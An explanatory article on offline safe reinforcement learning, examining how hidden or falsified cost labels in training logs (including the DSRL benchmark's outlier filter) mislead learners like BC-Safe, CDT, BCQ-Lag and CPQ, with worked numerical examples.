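# Robustness of offline learning to corrupted or mislabelled training records

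## Learning from fixed records under a safety limit

In offline learning, a machine learning program derives a rule for making decisions from a fixed set of past records, without being able to act and observe the results. This rule, called a policy, gives an action for each situation, or state, or a probability for each possible action. The records might be treatment histories, driving logs or robot telemetry. Some methods imitate the recorded decisions, while offline reinforcement learning methods try to improve on them by working out which decisions led to good results.

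A trajectory is one whole recorded episode, such as a single drive. Each step is a transition, made up of the state, the action, the next state, and a reward (a number for how well the step served the task). Where safety matters, a transition also has a cost, which is above zero when the step broke a safety rule.

People learn from old records mostly because experiments would be dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives the example of medicine, where clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with a fully trained policy and would not consider using a half-trained one. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the example of ships in the Singapore Strait, a narrow and crowded waterway where letting a program learn by trial and error would be too dangerous.

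All of this assumes that the data record harm correctly. If a reckless drive is logged with its costs missing or set to zero, its violation of the safety limit is hidden, and a learner may copy the drive or even rank it above the careful ones.

### Why an offline learner cannot check

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program acts, sees what happens and adjusts. If it overrates an action, it will soon take that action, get a poor result and lower its estimate. An offline program can't correct itself this way because it learns only from fixed records.

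To do better than the behaviour in the log, the program has to depart from it. Levine and colleagues describe this task as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened had the driver braked at a particular moment. The answers are least reliable where the records contain few examples of the states and actions that the new policy would visit. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy trained to pick the highest-valued action drifts towards unfamiliar actions whose values the program has overestimated, and that offline learning provides no new data to correct those estimates.

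Plain imitation can compound errors even when every recorded state comes with the best possible action. Levine and colleagues analyse this case for an imitator that errs with probability *e* on states like those in the log, over an episode of *H* steps. Ignoring a constant factor, the best upper bound on the number of mistakes grows as *H*²*e*. The bound would be *He* if the imitator could act and then obtain the right action for each state it reached. For 200 steps and an error probability of 0.001, these bounds are 40 and 0.2 mistakes. They differ because one mistake can lead to a state unlike anything in the log, where further mistakes follow.

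A false cost entry is even harder to correct. An online learner that wrongly rates a manoeuvre as harmless will try it and record new costs, which helps only if the cost sensor works. For an offline learner, the false entry may be the only evidence it ever has about that manoeuvre.

The usual precaution is to keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), for example, describes methods that cap the distance between the two. Xu and colleagues point out that when the log mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, a policy close to the log will reproduce some of the unsafe behaviour, so staying close and staying safe can be incompatible. Discarding the unsafe records removes this conflict but also removes some of the best-rewarded steps.

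### The constrained decision problem

The standard mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a cost function. ("Markov" means that those probabilities depend on the current state and action only.) For a trajectory τ of *T* steps, the reward return is the sum of its rewards and the cost return is the sum of its costs:

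$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

Write *R*(π) and *C*(π) for the expected values of these two sums when the policy π chooses the actions. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le \kappa$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward return among all policies whose expected cost return is at most κ. The number κ is the cost limit, which papers also call the threshold or budget. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same formula.

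The limit applies to the average cost across episodes. With κ = 10, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 100 in the tenth meets the limit exactly. Some researchers find this too lax, and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the limit with a requirement of zero cost along every trajectory. Most work on corrupted records uses the average.

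"Unsafe" has two meanings here. A policy is unsafe when its expected cost return exceeds the limit, and a single trajectory is unsafe when its own cost return exceeds the limit. Haroon and Fleming (2026) note in *Certified Safety Curation* that a trajectory with a cost of 26 against a limit of 25 counts as fully unsafe. The unsafe fraction of a training set is the share of its trajectories that are unsafe.

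To compare tasks with different limits, researchers divide the cost return by the limit to get the normalised cost. A normalised cost above 1 is unsafe. In Haroon and Fleming's experiments, a simulated running robot trained to imitate every record in its log had a cost return of 106 against a limit of 20, a normalised cost of 5.3.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains why errors in costs do more harm than errors in rewards. A learner uses reward estimates to rank policies, so an error that shifts them all equally does no harm. But it compares cost estimates with a fixed limit. If every cost estimate is five too low, a policy with a true cost return of 14 appears to meet a limit of 10. Hidden violations bias cost estimates downward in this way.

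### The learners

Six methods recur in the experiments. They differ mainly in what they do with the cost entries.

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to predict what the driver did in a given state. BC-All clones the entire log and ignores costs. BC-Safe uses costs only to select the trajectories whose cost return is within the limit, then clones those.

Liu and colleagues introduced the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a return-conditioned model, in 2023. At each step it receives the recent states and actions and two targets, the reward still to collect and the cost still allowed (80 and 10, say), and outputs an action meant to meet those targets. Some pairs of targets are impossible, so the training set includes extra examples that link such pairs to the highest-reward trajectory within the cost limit.

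BCQ-Lag starts from BCQ, an offline method that considers only actions resembling those in the log. It adds a penalty weight λ (a Lagrange multiplier) and a cost critic, a learned function that predicts the future cost of taking an action in a state. The policy maximises estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost. λ rises when the estimated cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

CPQ, from Xu and colleagues, also has a cost critic, but trains it to rate unfamiliar actions as over the limit. When CPQ estimates future reward, it assigns zero to any reward that would follow an action the critic rates as over the limit, whether the action is harmful or just unfamiliar.

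*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) weights each recorded state-action pair by how often the best policy would visit it relative to how often it appears in the log. It chooses weights that make the reward high while keeping the estimated cost within the safety limit. The cost estimate is deliberately pessimistic to allow for estimation error from a finite log.

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared all of these on DSRL, a benchmark of 38 simulated tasks and more than 75,000 trajectories. The simulator supplies the cost of every step, so the cost labels are correct. The table gives the average normalised cost for each of the benchmark's three suites, with normalised reward in brackets. A reward of 0 is roughly the lowest return recorded for the task, and 1 is roughly the highest.

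| Learner | SafetyGymnasium (navigation, running) | BulletSafetyGym (shorter robot tasks) | MetaDrive (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 3.03 (0.46) | 3.36 (0.64) | 2.06 (0.42) |
| BC-Safe | 0.75 (0.34) | 0.82 (0.52) | 0.58 (0.18) |
| CDT | 1.06 (0.54) | 1.04 (0.68) | 0.80 (0.42) |
| BCQ-Lag | 3.29 (0.50) | 3.11 (0.74) | 2.05 (0.54) |
| CPQ | 2.79 (0.27) | 1.12 (0.33) | 0.06 (−0.06) |
| COptiDICE | 2.65 (0.37) | 2.55 (0.55) | 2.77 (0.58) |

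Most of these methods exceed the safety limit even when trained on uncorrupted records. CPQ's results swing between extremes. On the driving tasks, it commits almost no safety violations but earns less than the lowest recorded return, presumably because the car hardly goes anywhere. The figures probably overstate how well the methods would perform in practice, because the team tuned each one by running it in the simulator, which a real offline user could not do.

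Newer results are similar. On fifteen DSRL tasks, Haroon and Fleming found that BC-Safe stayed within the limit on twelve, CDT on five, CPQ on four and COptiDICE on two. CPQ and CDT both did better in the papers that introduced them, on three and five tasks respectively. BC-Safe exceeded the limit on three tasks even though its training set contained no unsafe trajectories.

BC-Safe, the simplest learner, is therefore the most dependable in both comparisons, but it also relies most heavily on the labels. If an unsafe trajectory is mislabelled as safe, BC-Safe imitates it like any other.

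### The cost-reward plot

A scatter plot of the trajectories helps show how a dataset will affect a learner. Each trajectory is a point, with cost return on the horizontal axis and reward return on the vertical, and a vertical line marks the cost limit. Safe trajectories lie on or to the left of the line. In most datasets the top edge of the points rises to the right, because breaking the rule earns more reward. For example, a robot that ignores the speed limit covers more ground.

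Researchers call the points at the upper right tempting. Their high reward draws the policy towards them, and only their recorded cost keeps it away. In the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues measure this temptation by taking the best reward return within the limit and subtracting the best one at or beyond it. A negative gap means that the points with the highest reward are unsafe. As a share of the highest return in the dataset, the gap was −0.281 for a flying drone and only −0.005 for a simple car task, where staying within the limit gave up almost no reward.

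They also tested whether these points cause the trouble. They removed the trajectories that were both over the limit and better rewarded than those at the limit from two datasets, then trained methods that ignore cost. For the Decision Transformer, which CDT extends by adding a cost target, average normalised cost fell from 3.58 to 0.97 and reward did not change. For plain BCQ, cost fell from 4.2 to 0.85, but reward dropped by about a fifth. This test covered only two tasks, but the benchmark team also saw the converse in BulletSafetyGym, where deleting well-rewarded, low-cost trajectories usually raised both cost and reward.

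On this plot, a hidden violation is a point that has moved left across the cost limit with its reward unchanged. It lands above the trajectories that are truly safe, in the region most favoured by a learner trained for high reward at low cost. CDT's extra training examples are especially exposed because they rely on the best trajectory within the limit, and a single false record can become the best. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the danger, and their analysis of the gap assumes a clean dataset.

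### A thousand drives, and four ways to get them wrong

In an invented example, a company has logged 1,000 drives. Reward is progress towards the destination, and a drive incurs a cost of 1 for every second in which the car speeds or comes dangerously close to another road user. The cost limit is 10. Of the drives, 300 are actually within the limit and 700 are over it, so the unsafe fraction is 70 percent. If the 300 average a cost return of 4 and the 700 average 30, the whole log averages 22.2, and a policy that imitated it perfectly would have a normalised cost of 2.2. With correct labels, BC-Safe would train on the 300 drives within the limit.

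Now suppose that the harm label, which records whether a drive kept to the limit, is wrong at random for one drive in twenty. Then 35 of the 700 bad drives are labelled safe, and 15 of the 300 good ones are labelled unsafe and left out. BC-Safe trains on the resulting 320 drives, of which 35, or 11 percent, are bad. This share is higher than the 5 percent error rate because the records contain more bad drives than good ones.

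Systematic omission is different because the errors all go in the same direction. Suppose the cars have no distance sensor, and 100 of the 700 bad drives exceeded the limit only because the car was too close to others. All 100 now look safe, and they make up a quarter of the 400 drives labelled safe. Logging another 10,000 drives with the same equipment would not change that proportion. Benchmarks avoid this problem by construction, but Haroon and Fleming observe that outside them the difficulty is writing down a trustworthy cost function.

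An accurate record can also mislead. A driver who runs red lights through empty junctions comes close to nobody and logs no cost. Checking the log against video would reveal no errors, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the policy is safe. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows this problem with a small gambling example, in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others give random rewards. A return-conditioned model asked for a high return copies the gamblers who happened to win, even with unlimited data. A cost critic has some protection because it averages over similar runs, provided the log also contains the unlucky ones. BC-Safe has no such protection because it selects drives by their outcomes.

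Finally, someone may tamper with the log. Someone who wants the learned policy to be reckless will pick the fastest of the 700 drives and erase their costs, which moves those drives to the top of the safe side of the plot. With wider access, they could also rewrite states, actions and rewards. Theoretical work on corruption usually allows the adversary all of these changes and limits only the share of records they may alter, the contamination fraction ε. The outlier filter that comes with DSRL falls between luck and tampering, because Liu and colleagues motivate it by lucky runs but it works by rewriting the returns of high-cost trajectories.

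## How violations are hidden in a test dataset

To test how hidden violations affect a learner, researchers take a dataset with correct costs, falsify some of its records and train the learner on the result. Each falsified record is called a planted outlier and is usually an unsafe trajectory relabelled as safe. The outlier share is the percentage of records that are planted outliers.

### The noise filter in DSRL

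The DSRL benchmark includes a noise filter for this purpose. In the journal version of the benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Choose some trajectories with high cost returns.
2. Change their cost returns to values below the cost limit.
3. Change their reward returns to high values.
4. Train each learner at outlier shares of 0, 1, 5 and 10 percent, and run the resulting policies in the simulator.

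The description mentions no change to the recorded states or actions, so a learner that imitates a planted outlier imitates the original unsafe behaviour. The 2023 preprint describes the same design less precisely. It also has two plots of the outlier results, and Liu and colleagues note that the one in the appendix corrects the one in the main text.

The paper leaves some details for anyone repeating the test to decide, such as what counts as a high cost. The benchmark uses limits of 10, 20 and 40 for the BulletSafetyGym tasks, so a trajectory with a cost return of 15 is unsafe at a limit of 10 but safe at 20 or 40. In the car-running task, the highest cost return in the dataset is 40, so at a limit of 40 there are no violations to hide.

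The outlier share is ambiguous too. Liu and colleagues apply it to the high-cost trajectories alone in some sentences and to the whole dataset in another. The table shows how many of the drives labelled safe are actually unsafe under each reading, using the invented log of 1,000 drives (300 within the limit and 700 over it).

| Outlier share | As a share of the 700 unsafe drives | As a share of all 1,000 drives |
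|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 307 (2%) | 10 of 310 (3%) |
| 5% | 35 of 335 (10%) | 50 of 350 (14%) |
| 10% | 70 of 370 (19%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

In this log, the unsafe share of BC-Safe's training set is roughly two to three times the outlier share. This ratio is higher when fewer drives are safe. If only 100 of the 1,000 drives were truly safe, 50 planted outliers would make up a third of the drives labelled safe. Researchers who compare datasets or cost limits would do better to report the unsafe share of the training set than the outlier share alone.

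The filter is deterministic, so the same settings always produce the same dataset. Every learner therefore trains on the same planted outliers, which makes comparisons fair. But the spread between training runs then reflects only the randomness of training, not how much the result depends on which trajectories the filter chose. That choice could matter a lot when the outlier share is low. For example, 1 percent of the 651 trajectories in the car-running dataset is only six or seven trajectories.

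### The earlier version for CDT

Liu and colleagues had already used a simpler procedure in the CDT paper to test how much false records would damage CDT's extra training examples. They used one dataset, from a task in which a simulated drone earns reward for flying fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. They lowered the cost returns of some high-cost trajectories to below the cost limit and left the rewards unchanged. The share of these outliers was 0.1, 0.4, 1, 1.5 or 2 percent.

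Changing only the costs makes sense for the drone task, because the best unsafe flights earn far more reward than the best safe ones. Relabelling them as safe is enough to make them attractive to a learner. In the simple car task, a relabelled trajectory would earn little more than the truly safe ones, so a learner would gain little by favouring it. The DSRL filter also raises the reward, which makes planted outliers attractive in every task.

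The DSRL filter has the drawback of introducing a false cost and a false reward at once, so if a learner does worse, either error or the combination could be the cause. Testing with false costs alone, false rewards alone and both together would separate these causes. The CDT version is also closer to an ordinary reporting failure, such as a broken distance sensor that erases violations from a driving log without changing the car's arrival time.

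### One record, relabelled

As an invented example, suppose a drone flight lasts 200 steps and exceeds the speed limit in 60 of them. Each violation adds 1 to the cost return, which reaches 60 against a limit of 10. The flight earns a reward return of 900, while the best truly safe flight in the dataset earns 700. The CDT procedure might lower the cost return to 8 and leave the reward return at 900. The DSRL filter might lower the cost return to 8 and raise the reward return to 1,000. Either way, the unsafe flight now appears to be the best safe flight in the dataset.

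The effect on a learner depends on where the tester writes the lower cost return of 8. According to the readme for *DSRL*, the benchmark's software package, each dataset consists of seven arrays with one entry per step: the state, the next state, the action, the reward, the cost and two markers for the end of an episode. No array holds the cost return, so users calculate it by adding up the step costs. The filter takes a dataset and returns a modified one, so it probably rewrites the step entries. But neither the readme nor the benchmark paper explains how it spreads the lower total across the steps.

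A tester could falsify only the flight's total cost, which is stored in a separate list, and leave the step costs unchanged. BC-Safe would then clone the flight, because it selects trajectories by their totals. BCQ-Lag and CPQ would not be affected, because their cost critics learn from individual steps, where all 60 violations remain. These two learners would seem more robust than BC-Safe only because they never use the falsified total.

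Erasing 52 of the 60 step costs would mislead a cost critic, because it would train on 52 speeding steps marked as harmless. Multiplying every step cost by 8/60 also brings the total to 8, but each violation keeps a cost of about 0.13, so the critic can still learn that speeding has a higher cost than flying slowly. Scaled costs are also easy to spot, because the tasks in the CDT paper record step costs only as 0 or 1.

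CDT needs particular care because its input at every step includes the cost still to come. If the tester subtracts 52 from that cost throughout the flight, it starts at 8 and ends at −52, which is impossible in a genuine record. Erasing step costs instead makes it fall from 8 to 0 in the normal way.

### Other ways to corrupt the data

The two procedures make nearly the same design choices, and each choice has an alternative that tests something different.

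| Design choice | DSRL and CDT procedures | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Unsafe records become safe | Errors in both directions |
| Unit | Whole trajectories | Single steps |
| Type of error | Too little cost | Correct cost at the wrong time |
| Selection | High-cost trajectories, with no exact rule given | Random choice from all records, or the most damaging ones |
| Quantity | Several outlier shares | One fixed share |

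Direction matters more than it might seem. Let *h* be the proportion of steps that are harmful, and suppose a tester flips each step's label with probability *f*, whether the step is harmful or not. The expected proportion of steps labelled harmful is then

$$h(1-f) + (1-h)f = h + f(1-2h)$$

This is higher than *h* whenever fewer than half the steps are harmful. In the invented driving log, the average drive has a cost return of 22.2. If each drive lasts 600 seconds, with one label per second, 3.7 percent of the labels mark harm. Flipping 2 percent of all labels raises the average recorded cost to 33.3, because far more seconds are harmless than harmful. A drive with a true cost return of 4 would have a recorded cost of about 16 on average and drop out of BC-Safe's training set. Two-way flips therefore tend to make drives look more dangerous than they were. A learner that stays safe on such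 data may still fail when every error labels a harmful step as harmless.

Corrupting single steps independently mostly hides drives that were slightly over the limit, whereas the DSRL and CDT procedures, which corrupt whole trajectories, hide the high-cost ones. Suppose each violation has a 20 percent chance of going unrecorded, independently of the others. A drive with 12 violations meets the limit of 10 if at least two are omitted, which happens about 73 percent of the time. A drive with 30 violations would need at least 20 omissions, which almost never happens.

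A log can also record a cost of the right size at the wrong time. Suppose a driver cuts in too close, then brakes to restore the gap, and the log records the cost a few seconds late. BC-Safe is unaffected because the total is still correct. A cost critic still links the cost to cutting in, but also links it to braking. If the log records the cost before the driver cuts in, the critic doesn't link it to cutting in at all.

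Selecting records at random imitates accidents, while targeting specific records imitates sabotage, such as the deliberate poisoning of data for offline safe learning that Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026) study. Targeting should matter most for learners that give extra weight to the best records. For CDT, a few high-reward outliers could do more damage than many mediocre ones. BC-Safe treats every selected trajectory the same, so the number of outliers should matter more than their rewards.

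A test should use a range of outlier shares, because a single share can't show whether damage builds up gradually or appears suddenly. The range has to include zero, because without a clean run a tester could mistake a learner's ordinary failures for an effect of the outliers. The upper end matters too. In the earlier example of cars without distance sensors, 100 of the 1,000 drives, or 10%, had hidden violations. The highest outlier share was also 10% in the DSRL test, but only 2% in the CDT test.

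### Scoring on true costs

The tester must score the trained policy on true costs, even if the training data contain false ones. Suppose a policy learns to fly exactly like the relabelled drone. Its true cost return is 60, six times the limit. Its score would be only 8 under the false label, a normalised cost of 0.8, so a policy thoroughly misled by the planted outlier would appear both safe and highly rewarded.

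DSRL avoids this by running every policy in the simulator, which the filter does not change. For the main benchmark results, Liu and colleagues ran 20 episodes for each combination of three training runs and three cost limits, or 180 episodes per learner and task. They scored each policy at the end of training rather than at its safest point during training.

Rewards need a fixed scale as well. Liu and colleagues use the same scale for a task, regardless of which filtered dataset the learner used. If clean drone flights earn between 0 and 900, a policy that earns 720 scores 0.8. If the scale came from the filtered dataset, which includes the false return of 1,000, the same policy would score 0.72. The CDT paper takes its scale from the dataset, but its planted outliers keep their original rewards, so they don't distort the scale.

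The clean simulator gives CDT help it might not get in practice. As CDT acts, it subtracts each step's cost from the cost still allowed, and the simulator supplies the correct cost. A car whose faulty sensor corrupted the training log would probably have the same sensor on the road. CDT would then keep acting as if it had most of its allowance left. A tester could cover this case by giving the policy faulty costs during the run and using the true costs only for the score.

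### Omissions that share a source

The DSRL and CDT procedures select trajectories by their costs, regardless of source. Real omissions often share a source, such as a hospital that doesn't record falls, a lorry with a broken sensor or an operator who never files incident reports.

The same number of false records can do more harm when they are concentrated in one depot than when they are spread evenly. Suppose the 1,000 drives come equally from ten depots, each with 70 unsafe drives, and 70 of the 700 unsafe drives are recorded with a cost of 5 instead of the true 30. If the false records are spread evenly and drivers everywhere have similar habits, nine out of ten records of a bad habit are still correct. A cost critic that averages over them predicts a cost of 27.5, well above the limit of 10. If all 70 false records come from one depot with its own roads and its own habits, every record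 of those unsafe habits is false, and the critic predicts 5.

Defences that work on scattered omissions may also fail on omissions with a common source. For example, one defence removes trajectories that lie almost alone on the cost-reward plot, but 70 similar drives from one depot would form a cluster.

The DSRL datasets are poorly suited to simulating this, because none of their seven arrays identifies the source of a trajectory or the type of violation. In the MetaDrive driving tasks, a cost can come from a collision, leaving the road or speeding, but the dataset has a single cost entry for each step. To imitate a missing speed sensor, a tester would have to work out which costs came from speeding and erase only those.

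Planted outliers also differ from the lucky runs that Liu and colleagues cite as motivation. In some SafetyGymnasium tasks, a robot may happen to start with a clear path to its goal and reach it without breaking a rule. The record of that run is accurate, and copying it from the same starting point would be safe. A planted outlier has a false label, which the recorded states may reveal. The drone's cost depends only on its position and speed, so anyone with those readings can recalculate it. But if a medical record omits a harm, the rest of the record may contain no evidence of it.

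Some harmful episodes never enter the log. DSRL has a filter that can roughly simulate this by deleting trajectories within chosen ranges of reward and cost. A tester could use it to remove the worst crashes from a driving dataset. Every remaining label would be correct, but the learner would have no examples of what leads to a serious crash.

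## How constrained learners respond to hidden violations

A planted outlier's effect depends on how the learner uses recorded costs. BC-Safe imitates the outlier, CDT may copy it into many extra training examples, and a cost critic averages its false costs with true ones. In theory, the damage should therefore grow at different rates for each learner as the share of outliers rises. The DSRL outlier test gives some evidence on whether it does.

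### BC-Safe clones the outlier

BC-Safe checks each trajectory only once, when it compares the recorded cost return with the limit. In the invented log of 1,000 drives, a tester who relabels 2 percent of the 700 unsafe drives as safe adds 14 drives to the 300 safe ones. BC-Safe then clones 314 drives, of which 4.5 percent are unsafe. If the tester relabels 10 percent, the unsafe share rises to 19 percent (70 of 370 drives), as calculated earlier.

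More generally, let *u* be the unsafe fraction of the log and *p* the share of unsafe trajectories that the tester relabels. The unsafe share of BC-Safe's training set is

$$q=\frac{pu}{1-u+pu}$$

A stricter cost limit makes more of the log unsafe, so the same rate of mislabelling puts a larger share of unsafe records among those labelled safe. If 2 percent of unsafe records are mislabelled as safe, that share is 2 percent when half the log is unsafe and 15 percent when nine-tenths of it is.

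The safe drives have an average cost return of 4 and the unsafe ones 30. A policy that imitated the contaminated set perfectly would average 5.2 with 14 relabelled drives and 8.9 with 70, both within the limit of 10. It would reach the limit at 90 relabelled drives, or 13 percent of the unsafe ones. But the DSRL filter picks high-cost trajectories, and if the relabelled drives averaged 60, 36 of them would be enough to reach the limit.

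The average also doesn't show how many trips include a violation. A clone chooses its action separately in each state, so its violations are scattered across many trips rather than confined to one reckless trip in every 22. Suppose each trip has 20 junctions, and at every junction 4.5 percent of the records show a driver rushing through. A clone that reproduced those frequencies would rush through at least one junction on 60 percent of its trips.

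Real clones can do better or worse than this arithmetic suggests. In the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues cloned different parts of the same clean datasets. On the drone-running task, a clone of the safe flights had a normalised cost of 0 and a reward of 33 on a scale of 0 to 100, while a clone of the high-cost flights had a cost of 4.17 and a reward of 67. Cloning every flight gave a reward of 50, halfway between the two, but a cost of only 0.28. Averaging could explain this, because a drone that flies at a medium speed earns a medium reward and may still stay under the speed limit.

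On the drone-circling task, however, the policy cloned from all the data had a cost of 2.81, closer to that of the policy cloned from high-cost data (3.89) than to that of the one cloned from safe data (0.56). A few outliers might therefore harm BC-Safe considerably on one task but not on another.

### CDT can copy one outlier many times

To make CDT's extra training examples for impossible pairs of targets, Liu and colleagues repeat these steps for a chosen number of samples:

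1. Draw a cost target κ at random between the lowest and highest cost returns in the dataset.
2. Draw a reward target ρ at random between the best reward return recorded at that cost and a preset maximum.
3. Among all trajectories with a cost return of at most κ, find the one with the highest reward return. Call it τ*.
4. Copy the states and actions of τ*. At every step of the copy, add ρ − *R*(τ*) to the reward still to collect and κ − *C*(τ*) to the cost still allowed.
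5. Add the copy to the dataset.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$\tau^*=\arg\max_{\tau:\,C(\tau)\le\kappa} R(\tau)$$

An outlier with a false low cost can win step 3 for a wide range of cost targets.

The drone flight from the earlier example has a true cost return of 60, a recorded cost return of 8 and a reward return of 900. Suppose the recorded costs in the dataset run from 0 to 80, and correctly recorded flights earn more than 900 only at a cost of 60 or above. Step 3 then selects the mislabelled flight for every cost target from 8 up to 60. That is 65 percent of the range, so about 65 percent of the added examples would copy this one flight. A user who asks for a reward of 750 at a cost of 10 should get something like the best truly safe flight, which earns 700, but the contaminated examples train CDT to respond with a flight that breaks the speed limit 60 times.

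The position of the outliers matters more here than their number. If a tester plants twenty, only those with the highest reward at some cost target are selected in step 3, and the rest enter training as ordinary records. CDT's cost should therefore jump when a small share of the records are outliers and then level off as the share grows, whereas BC-Safe's should climb more steadily. Liu and colleagues ran CDT's own outlier test only with two protections in place, so it doesn't show how large the jump would be without them.

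Dropping the added examples would remove this route, but it would also raise CDT's cost on clean data. On five clean tasks, CDT's average normalised cost was 0.72 with the examples and 1.54 without them, and it exceeded the limit on all five when they were left out.

CDT also draws each action at random from a learned distribution, which may reduce the effect of an outlier. Liu and colleagues give an example with three actions, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and true costs of 0, 0 and 10. A learner that wrongly treats the third action as safe and always takes the action with the highest reward incurs a cost of 10. One that chooses actions in proportion to their rewards takes the third half the time and incurs 5 on average. Their example concerns an action missing from the log, but the arithmetic is the same for an action whose cost was erased.

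Newer methods also rely on the best trajectories that appear safe. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses CDT's relabelling step, so it could select the same outlier. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first keeps the trajectories whose recorded cost is within the limit, then shifts their cost targets to match the limit. A flight relabelled as safe would pass this filter.

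*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) introduces TraC, which treats the safe trajectories with the highest rewards as desirable, and all unsafe trajectories and some low-reward safe ones as undesirable. It then trains a policy to produce desirable trajectories and avoid undesirable ones. If TraC kept the faster half of the 370 drives labelled safe, and all 70 outliers were fast, 38 percent of the desirable drives would be unsafe, twice the share in BC-Safe's training set. But TraC also learns to avoid the 630 correctly labelled unsafe drives, which could offset some of the damage if the outliers resemble them. TraC would be useful to include in the outlier test, because its average cost on clean data was within the limit in all three DSRL suites.

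### A cost critic learns from false costs

BCQ-Lag depends on its cost critic to set the penalty weight λ. Liu and colleagues use an update rule borrowed from control engineering. Let *e* be the estimated cost return minus the limit at each update. Then

$$\lambda_i = K_P\,e_i + K_I\max\Big(0,\sum_{j\le i}e_j\Big)+K_D\max(0,\,e_i-e_{i-1})$$

The three terms respond to the current excess, the accumulated excess and any recent increase. In the benchmark, Liu and colleagues set the constants to 0.1, 0.003 and 0.001.

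Suppose a policy's true cost return is 15 and the limit is 10. With an accurate critic, *e* is 5. The first term contributes 0.5 and, after 100 updates, the second contributes 1.5, so λ is about 2. If the critic instead estimates the cost at 9, *e* is −1 and no excess accumulates. The penalty disappears, and training can then increase the policy's reward at an unsafe cost.

Scattered outliers alone should not distort a critic's estimates that much. In the earlier example of false records spread evenly across ten depots, the critic's estimate for a bad habit was only about 8 percent too low. A policy constrained to an estimated cost of 10 would then have a true cost of about 10.9. A tester would have to falsify 80 percent of the habit's records to make the habit itself look safe.

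Training could amplify this small error, because it pushes the policy toward actions whose costs the critic underestimates. A neural network can also fit a few unusual trajectories closely instead of averaging them with the rest, especially when few other records lie near them.

CPQ responds more abruptly than BCQ-Lag because it counts future reward either in full or not at all. If an outlier lowers an estimate from 10.5 to 9.6 when the limit is 10, CPQ starts counting in full a reward of 700 that it had been ignoring, whereas BCQ-Lag would only reduce its penalty.

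COptiDICE could give too much weight to steps with a high reward and a cost falsely recorded as low, because doing so raises the estimated reward without using up the cost limit. Its pessimistic cost estimate provides some margin, but more records with the same false labels would shrink that margin without correcting the error.

### Clean-data failures

The table shows how each learner performs without outliers, as a baseline for the outlier results. It counts the tasks on which each learner's average normalised cost was at most 1 in the benchmark results of Liu and colleagues, with a higher cost counting as a failure. BEAR-Lag is related to BCQ-Lag but is built on another offline method, BEAR.

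| Learner | SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 6 | 1 |
| BC-Safe | 17 | 6 |
| CDT | 9 | 5 |
| BCQ-Lag | 6 | 1 |
| BEAR-Lag | 4 | 1 |
| CPQ | 7 | 4 |
| COptiDICE | 6 | 2 |

BC-Safe is the only one whose average cost is within the limit in both suites, so it is the only one that outliers could turn from safe to unsafe on both averages. CDT starts just above the limit and BCQ-Lag at more than three times the limit. For learners like these, the useful measure is the change from the clean run:

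$$\Delta(p)=C_{\text{norm}}(p)-C_{\text{norm}}(0)$$

A BCQ-Lag policy with a normalised cost of 3.5 at a 10 percent outlier share would be badly unsafe, but on average only about 0.2 to 0.4 of that cost would be associated with the outliers.

BC-Safe starts closer to the cost limit in the benchmark than in the invented log, with a clean cost of 0.82 in BulletSafetyGym. If the relabelled trajectories averaged three times the limit and BC-Safe's cost matched the average of its training data, it would exceed the limit once outliers made up about 8 percent of that data. In a log with 300 safe drives and 700 unsafe ones, that would be only 27 or 28 relabelled drives, or 4 percent of the unsafe ones.

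### The DSRL outlier results

Liu and colleagues report outlier results for SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym, but not for the MetaDrive driving tasks. They plot reward and cost averaged over each suite, but don't include a table of values.

According to the paper, several learners deteriorated sharply, but the only example it names is CPQ, whose reward fell substantially and whose cost rose in SafetyGymnasium. The 2023 preprint makes this statement beside both its original plot and the corrected one, so the correction did not overturn the finding.

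CPQ was already far over the limit in that suite without outliers, with an average cost of 2.79 on clean data. Because the results with outliers were not published for each task, it is hard to tell how many tasks the outliers made worse. Two of the 21 tasks, in which a simulated car must reach the correct button, had clean costs of 9.66 and 12.51 and made up 38 percent of CPQ's total. If outliers doubled the higher of these and changed nothing else, the suite average would rise from 2.79 to 3.39.

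The results for the other learners only weakly test the proposed mechanisms. Liu and colleagues don't single out BC-Safe, and this omission is consistent with either the gradual rise that the contamination arithmetic predicts or almost no rise. An early jump followed by a plateau would support the explanation based on CDT's added examples, but only if the protections from the CDT paper were off, and the benchmark paper doesn't describe their settings for this test.

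### Why CPQ declined

The false-cost explanation fits part of CPQ's decline. CPQ's cost rose, as expected if the critic had started to rate harmful actions as safe. But a policy that had only become riskier should usually have earned more reward, and CPQ earned less.

The DSRL filter's false rewards might account for that, because CPQ may have optimized for rewards that the simulator never gave. The tasks themselves could also explain it. In many SafetyGymnasium tasks, Liu and colleagues found no clear tendency for cost to rise with reward, partly because each episode starts from a random position. A robot that hits more hazards in these tasks may also reach fewer goals.

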